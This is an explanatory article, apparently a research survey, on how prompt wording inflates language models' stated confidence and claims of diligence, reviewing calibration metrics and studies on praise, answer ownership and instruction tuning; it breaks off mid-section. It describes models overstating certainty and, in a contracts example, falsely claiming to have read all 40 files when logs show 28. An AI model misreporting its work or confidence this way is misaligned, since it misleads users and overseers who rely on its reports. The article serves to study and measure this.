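# Prompt-Induced Inflation of Language Models' Stated Confidence and Claims of Diligence

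## What counts as inflated confidence or inflated diligence

People who use language models for research, programming or document review often want to know how sure the model is of its answer and how thoroughly it checked. The wording of the prompt can change what the model reports about both. Prompt-induced inflation is a rise in stated confidence or claimed diligence that comes from the prompt's wording, or from repeated prompting, when the answers have become no more accurate and the model has done no more work.

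Suppose a user gives a model 40 supplier contracts and asks which of them allow early termination without a penalty. The model names three. When the user asks how sure it is and whether it read everything, the model says it is 80% sure and read all 40 contracts. The 80% is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and anyone can check the answer by reading the contracts. The statement that it read all 40 is a diligence claim, a claim about what the model did, and can mostly be checked against a log of the files it opened. If the user had instead asked, "You're certain, and you went through every one, right?", that would have been a leading prompt, because it contains the reply the user hopes for.

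Researchers have studied models' stated confidence far more than their claims of diligence, so most of the definitions below come from work on confidence. The measure for diligence follows the same form.

### Stated and internal confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports in words or as a number. Many papers call it verbalized or linguistic confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted 30 models for an answer and a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). They divided the score by ten to compare it with probabilities.

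Internal confidence is a measure of a model's certainty that researchers compute from its probabilities, repeated samples or activations rather than from its stated confidence. These methods do not always agree.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is answer-token probability. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every candidate for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the label "(B)", relative to the other labels, serves as its confidence in B. Free-form answers are harder to measure this way because one answer can take many forms. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them.

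The same paper introduced P(True). Researchers show the model an answer it has proposed, ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it puts on (A). When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) matched accuracy poorly and was usually close to 50%, but adding a few examples improved the match. P(True) is similar to stated confidence because researchers also get it by questioning the model, but they measure the probability of an answer rather than reading the model's written statement of confidence.

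Semantic entropy works from repeated answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to one question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the probability of meaning-group c. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one group, to use the illustration that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Five samples that all mean Paris yield an entropy of 0, while four for Paris and one for Lyon yield about 0.5 if each sample counts equally. Low entropy indicates high confidence, with an obvious blind spot: a model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 0.

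An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on the numbers inside a network's layers to predict whether the model's answer is correct. It can detect consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. But it needs labelled examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

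None of these signals is the model's "true" confidence. Farquhar and colleagues compared three of them over 30 combinations of tasks and models by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698 and the probe 0.687, so even the best was well short of perfect. Those models are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may have changed. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues treat answer-token probability as a second channel to compare with stated confidence, and explicitly not as the truth about the model's confidence.

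### Accuracy, calibration and association

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches that share. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

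Nobody can check every level with a finite set of questions, so researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the n predictions into M bins of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

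Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each. ECE figures from two papers can therefore differ because of binning alone.

Association is a separate matter. It describes how far two confidence signals rise and fall together from question to question, and researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 1 means the signals move in perfect step and 0 means no linear relation. Correct answers do not enter into it. An invented model that answers 500 questions shows how far the two ideas can come apart:

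| Questions | Internal confidence | Correct answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 55% | 55 | 92% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 94% |
| 100 | 65% | 65 | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 98% |

The internal signal is perfectly calibrated. Stated confidence rises two points whenever internal confidence rises five, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. But the model reports 94% confidence on average and gets 60% of answers right. With ten bins of equal width, the first row falls in one bin (a gap of 40 points, weight 0.2) and the other four rows fall in the next (a gap of 32.5 points, weight 0.8). The ECE is therefore 0.08 + 0.26 = 0.34. A user could still use these scores to decide which answers to double-check first, but would be badly misled by taking "94%" literally.

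A milder version of this occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which developers train only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation between stated confidence and answer-token probability (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance) but a clearly worse ECE (0.287 against 0.191).

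ECE can also mislead in the other direction. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026) simulated an estimator that always reports 50% confidence on a set of questions where half the answers are right. Its ECE is 0.00 and its AUROC is 0.50, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring inflation of confidence

Because inflation is a change, measuring it takes two prompts: a neutral one and a leading one, on the same questions. The working measure is the change in mean stated confidence minus the change in accuracy:

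$$\text{inflation} = (C_{\text{leading}} - C_{\text{neutral}}) - (A_{\text{leading}} - A_{\text{neutral}})$$

where C is mean stated confidence and A is accuracy. Say that a model reports 80% on average under the neutral prompt and gets 70% right. Under the leading prompt it reports 88% and gets 71% right. Confidence rose by 8 points and accuracy by 1, so inflation is 7 points. Equivalently, the model was 10 points overconfident before and 17 points overconfident after.

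The measure applies only when the model's stated confidence rises. If confidence stays at 80% while accuracy drops to 65%, the subtraction also yields a positive number, but the prompt has made the answers worse without changing the stated confidence.

Inflation differs from miscalibration. A model might report 60% confidence and get 70% of its answers right. If a flattering prompt raises its reported confidence to 70% without changing its accuracy, its calibration happens to improve. It still seems right to count the 10-point rise as inflation, since nothing about the answers justified it and the same prompt might raise confidence just as much on questions where the model was already overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) would hide the problem because it discards the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

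A prompt that raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it by as much on right ones shows no inflation on average, although it has made the reports worse. Small samples are also a problem, since on 200 questions one percentage point of accuracy is two answers. But if the answer to a question is the same under both prompts, its accuracy is the same too, and any rise in stated confidence is entirely inflation. Xia and colleagues use a related test, called robustness, which holds the answer's meaning fixed and measures how much the confidence score changes when the prompt format varies. Most of the methods they tested did well, but their prompt variations were rewordings with the same meaning, whereas a leading prompt adds a suggestion.

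Zhang and colleagues use "confidence inflation" somewhat differently, for cases where tone or framing raises stated confidence without improving its association with the internal signal. Their criterion can be applied without knowing the correct answers, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and any errors in the internal signal carry over to it. Accuracy is the better measure when the correct answers are known.

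### Measuring inflation of diligence

A claim of diligence is checked against a record of the model's work, much as stated confidence is checked against accuracy. A model handles files through tool calls, which are requests to a program to open a file, run a search or execute code, and the surrounding software can log each call and its result. A diligence claim that contradicts this record is an overclaim. In the example of the 40 contracts, the model claims to have reviewed all 40, but its log shows that it opened only 28.

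A single overclaim does not show that the prompt caused it. Suppose a model opens 28 files and reports 28 when asked a neutral question, but opens 28 and reports 40 when asked a leading one. The claim rose by 12 files and the work did not change, so the inflation is 12 files. If the model had also reported 40 under the neutral question, the report would be just as false, but the leading wording would not have inflated it.

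A claim such as "I read all 40 files" is easy to compare with the log because both count files. "I checked this carefully" has no obvious count to compare. Even for the claim about files, a log entry shows only that the model opened a document and received its contents, not that the contents affected the answer. The log can therefore refute the claim more readily than it can confirm it.

### When a higher report is earned

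A prompt can raise a model's stated confidence or claimed diligence without inflating it, if accuracy or work done rises by the same amount. If a user writes "open every contract before you answer" and the model opens all 40 and reports 40, both figures are 12 higher than in the neutral case and inflation is zero. If it opens 34 and reports 40, inflation is 6, because the number reported rose by 12 and the number opened rose by only 6. An instruction to work through a problem step by step might raise confidence from 80% to 88% and accuracy from 70% to 78%. The model is still 10 points overconfident, but the prompt has not inflated its confidence.

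Kadavath and colleagues give an example of an appropriate rise in confidence. They trained models on bare questions to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before seeing any proposed answer. P(IK) still rose when the prompt included source material relevant to a trivia question or hints toward the solution of a mathematical word problem, and the models also responded sensibly to wrong or distracting hints. Sources and hints provide evidence about the question, unlike praise, criticism or "you're certain, right?" Researchers who want to isolate inflation vary such phrases, known as cues, while keeping the evidence the same.

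### Precedents in research on people

Psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, define a leading question as one that by its form or content "suggests to the witness what answer is desired" or leads the witness to it. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, varying the verb between students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The true speed affected the estimates much less than the verb did. The students' average estimate was 37.7 for a staged collision at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40.

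Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. The verb might tip an unsure witness toward the higher of two plausible numbers, or it might alter the memory itself. They showed 150 other students a film of an accident and asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass. There was none. Of the 50 students who had earlier read "smashed", 16 reported glass, against 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had received no question about speed. They took this as support for the idea that the wording had changed the memory. The same ambiguity arises with models, where a cue might move only the reported number or might move the internal signal as well. Researchers can often measure a model's internal signal directly, which the psychologists could not do with a witness's memory. Zhang and colleagues did so and found that praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks raised stated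 confidence and weakened its association with answer-token probability.

The nearest human parallel to inflated reports of both confidence and diligence comes from police lineups. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003), 253 people watched a video of a crime and picked the culprit from a set of photographs that did not include him, so every identification was wrong. Witnesses who were then told they had chosen the suspect recalled having been more confident, paid more attention and had a better view, although the feedback came after the viewing and could not have improved any of these. *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar experiment in which about 11% of witnesses who received no feedback said they had been positive or nearly positive, against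 45% of those told they were right. Wells and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, the effect largely disappeared when witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view and attention before the feedback.

Leading cues can come from more than a single question. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used "demand characteristics" to mean all the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis to participants, from campus rumour to the procedure itself. He argued that participants tend to play the "good subject" and behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He gave people about 2,000 sheets, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still working. The groups had only three or four people each, and Orne calls the work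 highly informal, but it illustrates that a request can produce actual work as well as the appearance of it.

Orne also suspected that cues are most effective when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. He thought that participants who became fully aware of what the experimenter expected tended to try especially hard to be honest, which could reverse the bias. He attributed this to the students' respect for science, so his explanation is no basis for predicting how a language model will respond. Still, the possibility of a reversal is a good reason to design experiments on leading prompts so that they can detect decreases in stated confidence or claimed diligence as readily as increases.

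## How a model produces a confidence statement, and why it can drift from accuracy

A language model states its confidence the same way it answers a question, by generating text one token at a time. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.55, "C" 0.30 and the other two options the rest. It outputs B. The user then asks how sure it is, from 0 to 100. The software adds this request to the transcript and runs the whole text through the network again. Most of the likely next tokens are now numbers. "90" might get 0.50, "95" might get 0.25 and "55" only 0.05, so the model outputs 90.

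The 0.55 comes from predicting which answer is likely to follow the question, and the 90 comes from predicting which number is likely to follow a request for a number. No step copies the first into the second. The network can still draw on its earlier computation, because the answer is in the transcript and the activations from processing it feed into later tokens. The stated number may therefore carry information about whether the answer is right. But replies to "how sure are you?" in the training data may usually have contained high numbers, and that alone could lead a model to output 90 for almost everything.

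Researchers also ask for the confidence score at different times. Zhang and colleagues had their models give an answer and a score in one reply. Others ask in a separate message after the answer, or before the model attempts the question. A score given before the attempt is a forecast of success, while one given after the answer can also depend on the answer's text.

### How closely stated confidence follows answer probability

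Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two free-form tasks. On the classification tasks, they correlated stated confidence with answer-token probability question by question. The average correlation was 0.135, which means that one signal explains about 2% of the variation in the other.

Averaging within each combination of model, task and prompt made the relation look much stronger. Those averages correlated at 0.483, but largely because instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on both measures. The correlation was 0.261 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Anyone deciding whether to trust one particular answer needs the question-level result. The calibration gap between the two groups, an ECE of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models against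 0.191 for base models, likewise comes from the classification tasks alone.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. For example, if a model's internal confidence is 55%, 70% and 95% on three questions and it reports 9 out of 10 each time, readers can't recover the difference. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) contains an extreme case. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard ten-option questions, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time. The four models in that comparison answered between 29% and 49% of the questions correctly.

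Zhang and colleagues supported their interpretation with regressions, in which the distribution of a model's stated scores generally predicted their agreement with answer-token probability better than the model's family, version or size did. More widely spread scores tracked answer-token probability more closely from question to question but differed from it more in size. A wide spread therefore helps rank answers but does not make the scores believable as probabilities. In a small test, the researchers drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when votes counted equally and 78.3% when they were weighted by the model's stated score.

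The lossy-channel picture needs a source to compare stated scores against, and answer-token probability is a flawed one. In larger instruction-tuned models, that probability is often close to 1 on most questions, so its correlation with the stated scores would be low however good those scores were. The two signals can also agree when both are misleading. On a task about humorous alterations of names, accuracy was relatively low but the correlation was high, perhaps because both signals followed how familiar the names looked. The regressions are correlational, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that widening the spread of stated scores would fix them.

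Other evidence casts doubt on the picture's implication that stated confidence is a degraded copy of one internal quantity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then gave them the option of abstaining. Stated confidence and recalibrated answer-token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in recalibrated probability. Given the activations, either signal added almost nothing to the prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both signals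 are incomplete readings of a richer internal state, which would make token probability another lossy output rather than the quantity that stated confidence copies.

### Components and directions inside the network

A forecasting experiment suggests that a model's internal state can be better calibrated than the confidence it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probabilities a forecasting model states with those from a probe on its activations. Stated confidence was close to calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

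The two signals ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The model's stated numbers had therefore kept the order of its forecasts but inflated the upper part of the scale. The probe was better calibrated partly because researchers had fitted it to known outcomes and had not fitted the stated numbers. But it stayed better calibrated on questions from sources outside its training data, including a sports site where its ECE was 0.064, against 0.178 for the stated numbers.

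*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines how a model's activations represent its accuracy and its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar had models from three families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answer every question 50 times, and used the share of correct answers as the question's true difficulty for that model. They then looked for directions, which are fixed patterns of change across the activations in one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, projecting the activations onto one direction gave a score that correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another direction predicted the number the model stated when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating.

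The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are normally close to perpendicular, so these two were about as unrelated as chance would make them. Miao and Ungar checked this with sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, compared with 79.1 for random sets. They interpret the miscalibration as a failure to read out information that the model already holds.

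Their other result is harder to interpret. They computed the two directions by a simpler method, contrasting high and low cases. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, they became opposed, reaching −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem gets mistaken for engagement, which inflates confidence. However, their joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and by their account they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The opposition therefore arose before any written reasoning, so the name fits the result poorly. Joint prompts may still change the relation between the directions, at least for models of this size.

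Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction causally affects stated confidence. Adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and pushed stated confidence toward it. This reduced ECE on the mathematics problems from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

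Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They tested two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, which first answered a question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they copied the transcript and replaced only that answer with the true one. They measured the model's preference for high ratings just before it produced the rating, as the average logit (raw score) of six high numbers minus that of six low ones. They kept only the cases in which this preference was much stronger for the model's own wrong answer than for the true one.

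Zhao and colleagues traced the difference back to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. These were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform information at a single position. The researchers treated the network as a graph of more than half a million connections. Keeping only 3,000 of these connections reproduced most of the preference for high scores, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74–79% of it. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also among the top ten on each of the other two sets, so the mechanism does not seem specific to one topic.

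Intervening on the top ten components improved calibration across the full question sets, including questions not used to find those components. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, subtracting a moderate amount of the overconfidence direction reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and overwriting the components completely reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. But ECE overstates the benefit of overwriting. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.161 after overwriting and 0.146 after moderate steering. Overwriting probably also erased some useful differences between answers. Gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, were smaller, with ECE falling by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

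A repeat of the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found similar components, but both this work and Miao and Ungar's used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Zhao and colleagues also selected cases of confident error to find the components, so they have explained one source of high scores but not the whole process by which a model rates itself.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

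A model's stated confidence might also reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran tested this with a two-stage task. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well the confidence rating predicted correctness with how well it predicted the decision.

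Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted a model's decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16. The gap was about as large for the four reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, as for the other four models. Recalibrated answer-token probability had no such gap. Stated confidence still contained some information about correctness, and the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

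The gap alone proves little, as Kumaran acknowledges. A model could show the same gap without any separate readiness to commit if its stated confidence were purely a noisy estimate of correctness and it abstained whenever that estimate fell below 60%. The rating would predict the decision perfectly, because the model would decide by comparing the rating with the threshold. It would predict correctness imperfectly, because some answers rated 80% would be wrong.

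To separate the two explanations, Kumaran removed from stated confidence the part that answer-token probability could predict. If the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder of the worded ratings still predicted whether the model would later abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Applied just after the answer, before the model had received the question about abstaining, they predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66. The two probe directions were almost exactly perpendicular. Shifting activations along the part of the confidence direction not shared with token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

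The argument assumes that answer-token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. This assumption is reasonable for the non-reasoning models, where that probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. It is much weaker for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven reasoning-model comparisons where both signals were available. So although the behavioural gap holds across both kinds of model, the case for a separate commitment component rests mainly on the non-reasoning ones.

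If Kumaran is right, a prompt could raise a model's stated confidence by making it more likely to stand behind its answer, without providing any evidence that the answer is correct. This could explain why praise and criticism affect stated confidence, but Kumaran's experiments did not vary either.

### Answers marked as the model's own

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Chat systems format a conversation with a chat template, which marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and then asked for a confidence rating. The study tested six open models on MMLU and measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage,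 and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn than in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the phrases. The rise was similar for right and wrong answers, so it did not help distinguish them. Because only one of the four options can be correct, a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore greatly reduced overconfidence but did not remove it.

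Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would predict the opposite, that a model rates the user's answer higher. They interpret the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which a model treats having produced an answer as a reason to believe it. But in the MMLU experiment they put all four options into the assistant's turn, one after another, including those the model would not have chosen. The text's position in the transcript was enough to produce the effect, though the wording also differed slightly, with the percentage prompt asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

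The remedy is for a user or developer to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this reduced ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for the phrases. The abstract reports the last figure as an improvement of "up to 26%", which therefore means a drop of 26 points in calibration error, averaged over the six models for one rating method. In a separate test, GPT-5.2's confidence was also 7.6 to 22.2 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn.

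The gain on MMLU may overstate the remedy's benefit. Three of the four options in each question are wrong, so almost any method that lowers confidence in every option will improve calibration there. A model's actual answers are right far more than a quarter of the time, so lowering its confidence in them by the same amount could make it underconfident. The remedy also helped on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, though by less, and the study did not cover tasks without a clear correct answer. It is the easiest to apply of the corrections described so far because it needs no retraining or access to activations.

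### Phrases in reasoning text

A model's written reasoning may also influence the confidence it states, because the network processes that reasoning before it answers. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases that accompany high or low confidence. They collected reasoning from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and fitted a regression that predicted confidence from the phrases of one to five words in each text. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, an internal signal, so their results apply only indirectly to stated confidence.

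Several phrases that sound hesitant went with higher confidence. In a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, "wait", "hmm", "sure" and fragments such as "wait, let me double check" went with higher confidence, while "perhaps", "mistake" and "options wrong" went with lower confidence. In the corresponding Qwen model, "looking" and "option" went with higher confidence, and "stuck", "consider" and "perhaps" with lower. Few phrases had the same association across models. For example, "correct" went with higher confidence in Nvidia's Nemotron and lower confidence in Microsoft's Phi-4. Ozaki and colleagues could not conclude that any phrase raises or lowers confidence regardless of the model.

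A regression of this kind also reflects the subject of the question. "Subtract", "total" and "km upstream" were associated with lower confidence, most likely because they come from arithmetic problems, which the models found harder than reading questions. To test for causation, the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked with high confidence and compared the results with ordinary reasoning. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, stayed the same in one and rose in one. They conclude that suppressing such phrases calibrates models without reducing performance.

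Their results support a weaker conclusion. In the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve on four options. Calibration improved because the model became less confident as well as less accurate. The opposite instruction, to use the confidence-raising phrases, should have made calibration worse, yet it reduced ECE in five of the nine models. Telling a model which words to use seems to affect its reasoning well beyond those words. Suppression succeeded most clearly in Qwen3, where ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.6%, but the opposite instruction produced almost the same improvement.

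### Human preferences for assertive answers

Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate for the source of high stated confidence, and there is direct evidence that it harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, measuring confidence from answer-token probabilities. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Applying the chat template added another 2.7 points to ECE. The instruction-tuned models were also generally worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence. However, the comparison covers every step between the base model and the finished one, so it cannot identify which step is responsible.

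One possible cause of this drift is training on human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training rewards the language model for sounding sure whether or not it is right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) reported that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertively written answers. It also offered what it called preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output more assertive.

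Leng and colleagues found in 2025, according to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that reward models often favour highly confident responses regardless of correctness, and that this bias trains the language model to be overconfident. Xiao and colleagues reported the same year that optimising for human preferences can lead a model to neglect alternative answers that might be correct, so that its probabilities concentrate on one option. This would raise the model's internal confidence, while a preference for assertive wording would first affect what the model writes.

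The evidence for the separate links is therefore fairly good. Assertive writing can mislead human judges, reward models can favour confidence, and instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than their base versions. But it is still a conjecture that raters' preferences account for the particular mechanisms inside the network. Kumaran suggests that training may reward confidence signals that regulate style and caution without tying them to correctness, but says that the experiments do not identify the cause. Zhao and colleagues, who studied only instruction-tuned models, also suggest post-training as a possible cause. One rival explanation is that models imitate the way people express certainty in their training text. Miao and Ungar found that a confidence direction taken from base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions, so at least part of the mechanism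 existed before any rater was involved.

Models generate claims of diligence by the same process as statements of confidence. Training that rewards the appearance of finished work could inflate claims of diligence in a similar way, but none of these experiments measured them. Zhao and colleagues propose testing the effect of training on confidence directly, by comparing the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after learning from human feedback to see at which stage the components that raise its confidence appear or grow stronger.

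## How praise, criticism, personas and question wording move stated confidence

A user's first message may contain a compliment, an insult, a role for the model to play or a particular way of asking how sure it is, none of which is evidence about whether the answer is right. In experiments that vary one of these within a single prompt, praise has had a small effect on stated confidence. The way a prompt asks for the confidence score often matters more.

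### Remarks placed before the question

Zhang and colleagues tested praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks on three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B) and eight classification tasks. They wrote three versions of each kind and placed them at the start of the prompt, before the worked examples and the question. The praise included "Your last answer was perfect" and a line calling the model a genius. The criticism ranged from a complaint about mistakes in the last answer to a claim that the model knew nothing about logic, reasoning, math or grammar. One irrelevant remark was about discussing philosophy with a toaster. A separate test added an instruction to report true probabilities. The table shows averages across the three versions of each kind.

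| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Change | Correlation with answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | – | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | +0.18 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | +0.38 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | +0.23 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report true probabilities | 8.40 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

Praise raised stated confidence the most, by 0.38 points, or just under 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But irrelevant remarks raised it by 0.23, so if any sentence in front of the prompt has that effect, only 0.15 points can come from the praise itself. Criticism also raised confidence, by slightly less than the irrelevant remarks did. A model that treated criticism as information about its ability should have become less confident, so most of the effect seems to come from adding text rather than from what the text means.

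These differences are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of remark with the baseline but did not report a direct test of praise against irrelevant remarks. They ran eight comparisons, and a strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The rise after praise would still be significant (p = 0.0011), but the rises after criticism (p = 0.028) and irrelevant remarks (p = 0.021) would not. Praise itself could therefore account for more than 0.15 points of the rise.

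The three models also appear to be base versions, judging by their names and by the worked examples in the prompts, a format Zhang and colleagues used for base models. A base model processes "Your last answer was perfect" as the opening line of a document to continue. Instruction-tuned models, which most people use, might respond more strongly to praise or hardly at all, and this experiment does not show which.

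The results do not include accuracy under each kind of remark, so they do not show how much confidence rose relative to accuracy. A remark about a toaster probably did not make the models better at judging grammar, but the whole rise in confidence is under 4 points, so a change of a few points in accuracy, in either direction, would alter the conclusion.

There is some reason to expect accuracy to change. In 2023, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added expressions of certainty and doubt to the questions they gave language models. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression, and expressions of high certainty lowered it. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

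Praise might also improve a model's work. In a pre-registered experiment in *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants worked with ChatGPT over several turns, and some praised it by encouraging it to feel proud of its responses. The rated improvement in its answers averaged 3.70 in that group and 2.84 among participants who kept a neutral tone. These ratings measure perceived quality, not accuracy, and a conversation of several turns gives a model more chances to revise than a single prompt does.

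### Why the correlation fell

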